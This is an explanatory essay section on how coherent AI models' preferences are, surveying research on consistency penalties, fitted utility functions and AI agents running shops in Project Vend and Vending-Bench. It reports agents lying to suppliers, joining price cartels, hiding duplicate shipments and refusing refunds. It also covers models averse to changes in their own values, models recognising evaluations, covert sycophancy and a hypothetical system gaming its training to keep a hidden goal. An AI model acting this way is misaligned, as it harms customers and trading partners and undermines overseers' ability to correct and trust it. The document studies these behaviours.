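A developer can add a loss term that compares conversations. In Dragonevskiy's first training experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer factual questions and received a penalty equal to the profit of an exploiter who always chose the best available bet. The exploiter could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats.

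The penalty reduced the exploiter's median profit from negations to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only on the facts. But in two of the four runs, the model lost accuracy as it became coherent, and it did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that this happened in two ways, both of which left the exploiter with no profit. A model could give everything a probability of 50%, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation always added up to 100%. Or it could give extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

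For the second experiment he added an "anchor", a penalty for the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth on statements known to be true or false. He also kept the intermediate version from each run that did best on separate questions. The table gives averages over ten runs for each kind of training.

| Training | Profit from negations | Profit between formats | Accuracy on new facts |
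|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Facts, exploiter and anchor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs with the exploiter and the anchor met his standard for avoiding collapse. The models also became more consistent about chains of comparison, such as one mountain being higher than a second, which is higher than a third, although the exploiter had never bet on these. Training on facts alone had made them less consistent about such chains than the original model.

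A later test used the anchor without the exploiter. This cut the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118 but did not reduce conflicts between formats, so the improvement on those conflicts came from the exploiter. In another test, a small neural network replaced the exploiter and had to learn which bets to make. The share of its stakes on real inconsistencies rose from about half to 75%, and the rest went to decoys that could never guarantee a profit.

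The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. Inconsistency on negations fell to zero, but accuracy on facts dropped to 51% in one of the four runs. Even before this training, the larger model had low inconsistency and near-total confidence on almost everything, which suggests that some of its apparent coherence was the second kind of collapse. Dragonevskiy adds that the training does nothing to stop models from inventing facts.

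The collapsed models, like the prison governor, had more than one way to remove a contradiction. The anchor helped because geography questions have correct answers that the developer could look up.

### Penalising inconsistent preferences

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes similar penalties for inconsistent preferences. A developer would give a model a budget and a list of prices, ask it to choose what to buy, and repeat the question with different prices. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives the exact conditions under which some utility function could explain all the purchases. If the purchases violated these conditions, the developer would penalise the model in proportion to the size of the violation.

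One measure of that size is the critical cost efficiency index. The shopper who spent $10 a week on apples and pears could each week have bought the other week's basket for $8. Ordinarily, buying a basket counts as evidence that she prefers it to any other she could have afforded. The index measures how far her budget must shrink in these comparisons before the contradiction disappears. With a budget below $8, she could not have afforded the other week's basket in either week, so her choices no longer conflict. Her index is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

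These checks don't require people to judge which answers are good, so a developer could easily generate them in large numbers. Andrews suggests that a second model could search for questions that expose new violations, and that the model being trained should be penalized when its answer changes because a question is reworded. The developer would have to give the model a fixed role for each set of questions, because there is no reason for a model playing a retired investor to make the same choices as one playing a student.

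Andrews has not trained a model this way, but he cites evidence that related methods work for beliefs. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its forecasts more consistent, although that was not their aim. Chadwick and colleagues showed in the same year that exploiters could use both Dutch books and money pumps against language models, and they proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards. This could protect a user's money without changing the model's preferences.

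Andrews treats the penalties as an addition to other kinds of training, since a model that paid none could still have any utility function.

### Whether a loss function can punish bad goals

Developers already try to shape what models want, often by asking people which of two replies is better. A common method is to train a separate reward model to predict these judgments and then train the language model to produce replies with high predicted scores. Many reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each reply gets a score r, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is

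P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This puts every reply on a single scale, so the scores cannot form a circle even if the raters' judgments do. Suppose raters compare each pair of three replies 100 times. They choose a flattering reply over a blunt one 80 times, the blunt reply over an evasive one 70 times, and the evasive reply over the flattering one 60 times. In total, the flattering reply wins 120 comparisons and the others win 90 each. The best-fitting scores reproduce these totals, so they are equal for the blunt and evasive replies and give the flattering reply a 60% chance of beating either one.

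The reward model is now coherent, but it ranks the flattering reply above the evasive one, reversing the raters' majority. It became coherent because its formula cannot represent circular preferences, not because anyone lost money. The flattering reply scored highest because the raters had preferred it by such a wide margin in the first comparison. A language model trained on these scores would learn to flatter.

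A model trained on a coherent reward might not become coherent itself. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Their choices were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. The comparison does not establish which part of that training was responsible.

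Yudkowsky claims that reality penalizes false beliefs but not bad goals. The main objection also rests on human scoring. Critics answer that a loss function penalizes whatever the developer decides to score. If half the training examples reward decent conduct, a system that prefers cruelty will lose points as reliably as one that gets capital cities wrong. The feedback can also become more detailed as the system learns. For example, once it has learned not to lie, it can lose points for telling a murderer where the victim is hiding.

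The objection is correct that this kind of pressure could improve values in a way that money pumps cannot, but the improvement would come from the people who do the scoring. A model's temperature forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but a rater has to decide whether its advice to a grieving widow was kind. Training will pass on the rater's mistakes, as it did with the flattering reply. Raters also cannot judge a plan that is too complicated for them to follow, or penalise a system for a disaster that leaves nobody to score it.

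Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument return to the point that different goals can earn the same score. A developer might want an AI system to value diamonds, when the system actually wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If the system has worked out that its developer will keep it running if it makes diamonds, it will make as many as a system that values them and get the same score. A false belief can also survive training if it never affects an answer. But beliefs tend to depend on one another, so an error in arithmetic is likely to cause mistakes in many tasks. A system that has learned only half of what its developer wanted, and values carbon in general, is under no similar pressure to learn the rest unless some scored task distinguishes diamonds from coal.

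Critics reply that developers can write such tasks, since they control every score the system receives. For example, they could offer the diamond-maker a large amount of spare computing time and penalise it for using that time to work on pi. This would catch a system that believed the offer was genuine, but one that recognised the test would decline the offer and keep making diamonds.

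## How coherent language models' preferences are

Language models' preferences might become more consistent as the models become more capable, even though few developers aim for this. Researchers have tested for consistency by having models choose between pairs of options and checking the choices for contradictions. They define coherence in several ways, and only some of these kinds of coherence clearly increase with capability.

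### Fitting one utility function to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. They collected 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

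A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they fitted a utility function with random noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The model chooses as if it drew a new utility for each outcome from a bell curve every time and took the higher one. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve produces a value below z. If the kayak has an average utility of 1, the job at McDonald's has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the kayak about 76% of the time.

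Larger models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of them, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Results were weaker for open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. Even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little more than 60% of the time.

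These experiments reveal less about Completeness than about Transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's preferences as closer to complete if it chooses more decisively, but forcing the model to answer "A" or "B" can't show whether it is unable to rank the options. Someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would also pick one if those were the only answers allowed.

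Utility functions also fit the choices of some newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, among outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. But the models did not reliably work harder when success would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. A utility function can therefore summarise a model's answers about outcomes very well without being much use for predicting what the model will put effort into.

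One reason may be that the models didn't have to act on their answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two Quora-style questions and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional assignments, such as an estate agent's or an engineer's, and started work on it. Circular preferences among the questions were rarer in models that scored higher on a general index of ability (correlation −0.67).

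The result for professional assignments is much less secure. Some models strongly favoured the first option or the second, which can produce circular preferences when the order varies at random. After Wang and colleagues removed the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for professional assignments was only −0.25, which could easily be chance in a sample of 13 models. For the Quora questions it was still −0.60. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because a preference that depends on the order of the options is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for predicting which models can be exploited, since an exploiter would choose the order. But a model can stop favouring the first option without becoming any clearer about which work it prefers.

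### Whether better values come with coherence

Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable and their preferences more coherent, their values improved in some ways and worsened in others. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by force, but also to changes in their own values. The researchers tested the second aversion by including outcomes in which a model would come to prefer what it now ranked lower, and larger models disliked drastic reversals more. This fits Omohundro's prediction that a system would want to protect its utility function, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that they did not see models actively resisting such changes.

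The most troubling results concern how models value people. For each country, the researchers varied the number of lives at stake, N, and fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues could then calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. They note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

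This bias was visible only because GPT-4o's choices were consistent enough to fit a curve. Random choices would not have produced an exchange rate. But consistency didn't make the exchange rate fairer, just as it didn't improve the administrator who wanted his patients to die.

However, the exact rates may vary with the context in which a model is deployed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that this context changes how a model ranks countries. A model could therefore have consistent preferences within each of two applications but contradict itself between them, much as the models in Filbry and colleagues' study gave conflicting probabilities in separate chats.

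Larger models also had more similar utilities to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train their models on much of the same text. If so, the models could converge on a prejudice as easily as on a moral truth, and their similarity may not be the kind of convergence that Michael Smith expected among fully rational people.

The researchers changed the values of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. They used a language model to simulate the assembly, with citizen profiles drawn from US census data. Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias decreased. But the share of open-ended questions on which it chose its highest-utility answer fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so it acquired the new values without becoming better at acting on its utilities.

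Wang and colleagues' models had a similar mixture of preferences. They preferred questions where they could be very helpful and avoided those where an answer might do harm, but all 20 also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect was worth 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Given two otherwise equal questions, a model would avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that no longer flatters people may still avoid telling them something they don't want to hear.

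More capable models were also more averse to tedious work. When output length was matched across tasks, they were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task if it involved converting temperatures than if it involved inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues point out that developers are unlikely to have trained for this, since many customers want AI to do their tedious work. Language models labeled the questions and often disagreed about the labels, so some other feature of the questions may explain part of these results. Still, there is no sign that the preferences that grew stronger with ability were mainly admirable.

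### Making an option better in seven steps

A utility function may fit a set of choices well but fail when the options change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested whether models respond consistently when one option gets better. If a model prefers a generator to another outcome, it should also prefer a better generator to that outcome. If it prefers the better generator to the ordinary one but chooses the other outcome over the better generator, its preferences are circular.

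They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to write seven versions of each, from worst to best. After people had revised some of these sets and GPT-5.5 had checked them all, 100 sets remained. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, which produced 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose each of the seven versions of an outcome over one alternative. A curve counts as ordered if this win rate never falls from one version to the next better one. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% are ordered, but they would not be if the fifth were 45%.

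The table covers the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (writing out a chain of thought before answering). The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | Ordered, no reasoning | Ordered, with reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
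| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Larger models were not reliably more coherent in this sense. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version whether or not it reasoned, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent. Reasoning made five of the six models more consistent and GLM-4.5 less consistent. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 with reasoning did better than the largest without it.

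When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, almost all of them chose the higher step, which was the better version, more than 94% of the time. Their choices were inconsistent when they compared those steps with something else.

But the test is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. A single different answer out of 20 can make a curve fail, even if it otherwise rises steadily. An early version of GLM-4.5 that had learned only to predict text passed on 10.1% of curves, although 87.4% had a clear upward trend. A flat curve, however, passes. This is often right, since someone who would save a child from a terminal illness rather than receive a kayak need not change their mind when the kayak improves. But a model can also score well by ignoring the differences between the steps. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed but only 58.0% had a clear trend,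 so at least 22% passed without one. The share of curves with a clear trend fell in all six models when they reasoned, which suggests that some of the improvement came from flatter curves.

We would also expect a flat curve around 50% if the model's preferences had a gap. The person with the egg and the album still has no preference after someone adds a dollar to the egg. But gaps probably do not explain most of the results, because Ajayi and colleagues report that the models' win rates were usually close to 0% or 100%.

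The results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average model's curves were ordered 68% of the time for outcomes about life and species but only 38% for personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from. That is plausible, but the comparison uses only four ladders about life and species and three about freedom.

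### Several consistent rankings in one model

A model that has learned from people who disagree might switch between their views. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such switching explains models' contradictions better than random noise around a single ranking. Seven open models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, or which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. They also answered dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should hit.

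Noise alone can produce an occasional circle, so the researchers used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time. Then it must choose i over k at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices:

P(i over k) ≥ max[P(i over j), P(j over k)]

This must hold if every option has a fixed score, the noise is equally large for all options, and the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. The gap between i and k is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either.

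In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If it had made the first choice 70% of the time and the second 60%, a single ranking would require it to sacrifice the athlete rather than the old woman at least 70% of the time.

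Chawla and colleagues estimated how many violations a single noisy ranking would produce by chance. Almost every combination of model and task produced significantly more. The excess remained among answers to only one wording of the question with the options in one order, so position bias and changes in wording do not explain it.

They then fitted a mixture of several consistent rankings. For each choice, the model acts as if it picks a ranking at random and then follows it, with some noise. A mixture can easily create a circle, as the rankings of the fruits by flavour, how well they keep and price did. Suppose a model's order of sacrifice is athlete, executive, old woman a third of the time; executive, old woman, athlete another third; and old woman, athlete, executive the rest. It will then sacrifice the athlete before the executive two-thirds of the time, and likewise the executive before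 the old woman and the old woman before the athlete.

Mixtures usually predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking did, and much better for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. But they do not explain everything, because Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas fitted a single ranking best, even though the earlier test had found more contradictions than a single ranking should produce.

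The results conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. Their utility function lets the noise differ between outcomes, which can break strong stochastic transitivity even when the average utilities form a single ranking. For example, suppose i, j and k have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for i and 0.5 for the others. The language model will choose j over k 92% of the time but i over k only 74% of the time, because the utility of i varies so much. Unequal noise cannot explain the circle of choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Under Mazeika and colleagues' utility function, the language model chooses the outcome with the higher average utility more than half the time, so its majority choices can never form a circle.

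When Chawla and colleagues applied the method to human choices in the same dilemmas, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law over children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B resembled only the first component. Many people would prefer that to a mixture of the two, but a model that followed only the second would have been just as consistent.

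On the factual questions, the contradictions looked more like confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest American city in two of its components and 41st in the main one. Denver is 19th. City rankings can be checked against a census, but no comparable record exists for choices about whom to sacrifice.

### Details that should not matter

A model can rank options consistently and still respond to features that don't affect what it gets. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation as the measure of risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter.

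Two of the results support the view that models have stable preferences. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. The models' choices also nearly always satisfied Transitivity. After a correction for position bias, the success rate ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for GPT-4o and three other models.

That correction mattered because most models strongly favoured one position. When both portfolios were identical, GPT-4o chose the same letter more than 99% of the time. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could determine the choice when they are nearly equal.

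The models' choices also changed when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk. A chooser with a fixed utility function should ignore such an option, a requirement called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (distinct from the Independence axiom, which concerns lotteries). The researchers scored each comparison as 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds between the first two portfolios changed, so a score of 1 means no change. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 on a single comparison means that the odds changed about fifteenfold, enough to move the probability of choosing one of the two portfolios from 50% to 94%.

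The study included two sizes of the same generation in three model families (Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o), and the larger model scored worse in each. The measure may explain part of this. One extra percentage point of return changed Gemma 4's odds of choosing a portfolio far more than Llama 3.1 8B's, so a small shift in how Gemma valued a portfolio also changed its score much more. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability shows mainly when two options are almost equally good. A seller who wanted to steer a model towards one of two similar products could exploit this by adding a decoy.

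The models were all averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe each one with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. Consider a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with 15% and 35%. Qwen 3 8B, whose β is about 0.003, would choose the second, while Ministral 3 8B, at about 0.011, would choose the first. Neither choice is a mistake by the axioms. The researchers could also install an attitude to risk. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk and another to be more cautious, and both closely matched their targets.

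### Errors that vary between attempts

Coherence has a quite different meaning in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways an AI system might fail. It might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or its failures might follow no pattern. The researchers gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

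Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from random variation.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and one model always answers B. We score each option 1 if the model picks it and 0 otherwise, and calculate the error by adding up the squared differences from the correct scores. This model's error is 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another model answers A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Its average error is 1, of which 0.375 is bias and 0.625 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 62.5%. The second model is right more often but is more incoherent in this sense.

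Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, but that does not fully explain the rise. Among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

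The effect of model size depended on the task. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors on the hard questions, but their consistent errors decreased faster than their random ones. The same thing happened when the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks got closer to the right target, but a larger share of their remaining error was random.

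Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They caution that their tasks had well-specified goals. If a developer rewarded the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as the model improved, because the model would get better at producing what the developer had mistakenly asked for.

Error-incoherence doesn't measure preferences, because it requires a correct answer to compare with, and there is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer a kayak to a horse. An agent can also be coherent in one sense and incoherent in the other. The fruit trader who makes the same three losing swaps on every lap has circular preferences but scores 0, because the choices never vary. A perfectly coherent Caligula in charge of a hospital would also score 0, since he would harm his patients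 every time and all of his error would be bias. An agent with a consistent utility function might score above 0 if it chose at random between options it values equally and the test counted only one of them as correct.

### Which kinds of coherence increase with ability

The best evidence of improvement is that larger models have fewer circular preferences among very different outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found this, and Wang and colleagues found the same for questions that the models had to answer. There is no comparable trend in how consistently models respond to small improvements or in whether they ignore a useless third option. Both sets of results can be true of the same model, because a slight change in how it values a kayak will rarely affect its choice between a kayak and an end to poverty, but can easily reverse its choice between a kayak and something it values almost equally.

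If most of the remaining contradictions involve close calls, each one would leave a model only slightly worse off by its own standards, and an exploiter would gain little by finding it. They could then persist for the same reason small inconsistencies persist among shoppers. But GPT-OSS 20B's strong preference for sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete shows that not all of them are close calls.

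The results on reasoning also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared models that reasoned with the same models answering immediately, and found that reasoning usually made their choices more consistent. Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer and shorter reasoning by models that were already reasoning. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it much more, because random errors tend to cancel out. Extra reasoning may help a model check its answer, whereas an unusually long chain of thought may be a sign that the model has lost track of the problem.

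Many of the models in these studies are now old. Mazeika and colleagues' findings about the value of lives come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the largest Qwen3 model that Hägele and colleagues tested had only 32 billion parameters. The most capable models that Wang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones, in which circular preferences may well be rarer still. The other kinds of coherence show no steady trend, so the older results are a poor guide to newer models.

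Newer models may also be harder to test. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often recognise when someone is evaluating them. They doubt that this affected their own results much, because the models had to do the work they chose and it was rarely obvious which choice an evaluator would want. Recognising an evaluation is a greater problem for questions about whose life is worth more, where a model can easily guess which answer would look best.

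## What losses teach AI agents that run businesses

An AI agent that runs a shop can lose money every day, unlike a language model that contradicts itself in a questionnaire, and its accounts and messages help to show why. Trials of such agents can reveal which conduct leads to losses and what changes afterwards. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran most of these trials and describes them as tests of long-term coherence, by which it means keeping a long task on track. This differs from both error-incoherence and the coherence of preferences. None of the trials directly checked whether an agent's preferences satisfied the axioms, so a loss is not in itself evidence of inconsistent preferences.

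### An office shop and its discounts

In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and used the company's messaging system to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

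The employees soon talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without doing any research. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when almost all its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

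These losses are not evidence that Claudius had circular preferences, the kind a money pump exploits. Suppose a cube cost $80 and Claudius sold it for $60. A trader with consistent preferences would also lose $20 if it did not know the cost. The employees just kept asking for better deals. To show that Claudius's preferences were circular, they would have had to lead it through a series of swaps, each of which it preferred to make, back to the stock it started with.

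The discounts are harder to classify. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If Claudius preferred pleasing customers to making a profit, the discounts satisfied that preference and were a loss only by Anthropic's standards. Claudius also stopped the discounts and then resumed them, which looks more like a conflict between preferences on different days, as with Parfit's man and his Tuesday operation. But Claudius had to rely on notes because it could not access the shop's whole history at once, so it may have lost track of its decision to stop.

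Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase, when weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and had given Claudius better instructions and tools. One tool always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and another let it collect payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

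Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to increase the pressure on it to perform. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

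The people running the shop learned more from its losses than Claudius did. Anthropic did not train a model on those losses. Its staff studied what had gone wrong and changed the software and instructions. Some employees also grew tired of asking for deals. Because these changes overlapped, the results do not show how much each contributed.

Claudius also remained easy to fool. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. Claudius believed this and eventually announced that another employee was the new chief executive. The project's trials in offices and newsrooms lost more than $1,000, according to the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

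### A simulated year with one score

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, and stocks and prices the machine. It pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to exploit it by quoting unreasonable prices or changing the deal, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" when the year ends.

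Gullible agents do badly by this measure. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 deceived others less than its predecessors and showed none of the lying or power-seeking seen in other recent Claude models, though it still joined some price-fixing agreements. But it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left its vending machine mostly empty, and earned much less.

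Honesty did not necessarily make Opus 4.8 poor, since a truthful agent can still be suspicious and refuse to pay a swindler. Andon Labs also suspected a memory problem. When an agent's history grows too long, software compresses it and details are lost. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the software compressed its history more than twice as often. At a lower reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

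Claude Opus 5 then set a record with an average of $11,182, but its conduct was much worse. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These cartels cannot explain the record, because Opus 5 set it in separate runs with no competitors. The record was only $245 higher than Opus 4.7's average, well within the margin of about $2,100 either way that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's result.

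TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival bids when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. In six arena games, it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort, since there was no clear penalty. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model in the same games, paid $655 in refunds and still won, so success did not require refusing refunds.

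GPT-5.6 Sol did not always deal fairly either. In one game, the agents were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to the Ukrainian news article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). Sol had taken its rival's customers by giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin. Opus 5 sent an angry email and then matched the new price, and Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

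Opus 5 lost those sales by trusting a competitor, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could have made the same mistake. It responded to the loss by lowering its price. The episode gave it no reason to care less about money or to think customers deserved a price set without collusion.

### Honest and dishonest routes to a high balance

In September 2026, Andon Labs published results that do not fit the idea that ruthless agents win. The table shows average balances from solo runs, while the descriptions of conduct also cover the arena.

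| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in every arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
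| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. For example, Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had been paying, reduced each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

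A lie like this can save an agent money. In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a can for a soda, and its supplier refused its request for a lower price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. It would save $70 on an order of 200 cans. Quoting the true price might also have won a discount, but the simulation didn't penalize the lie.

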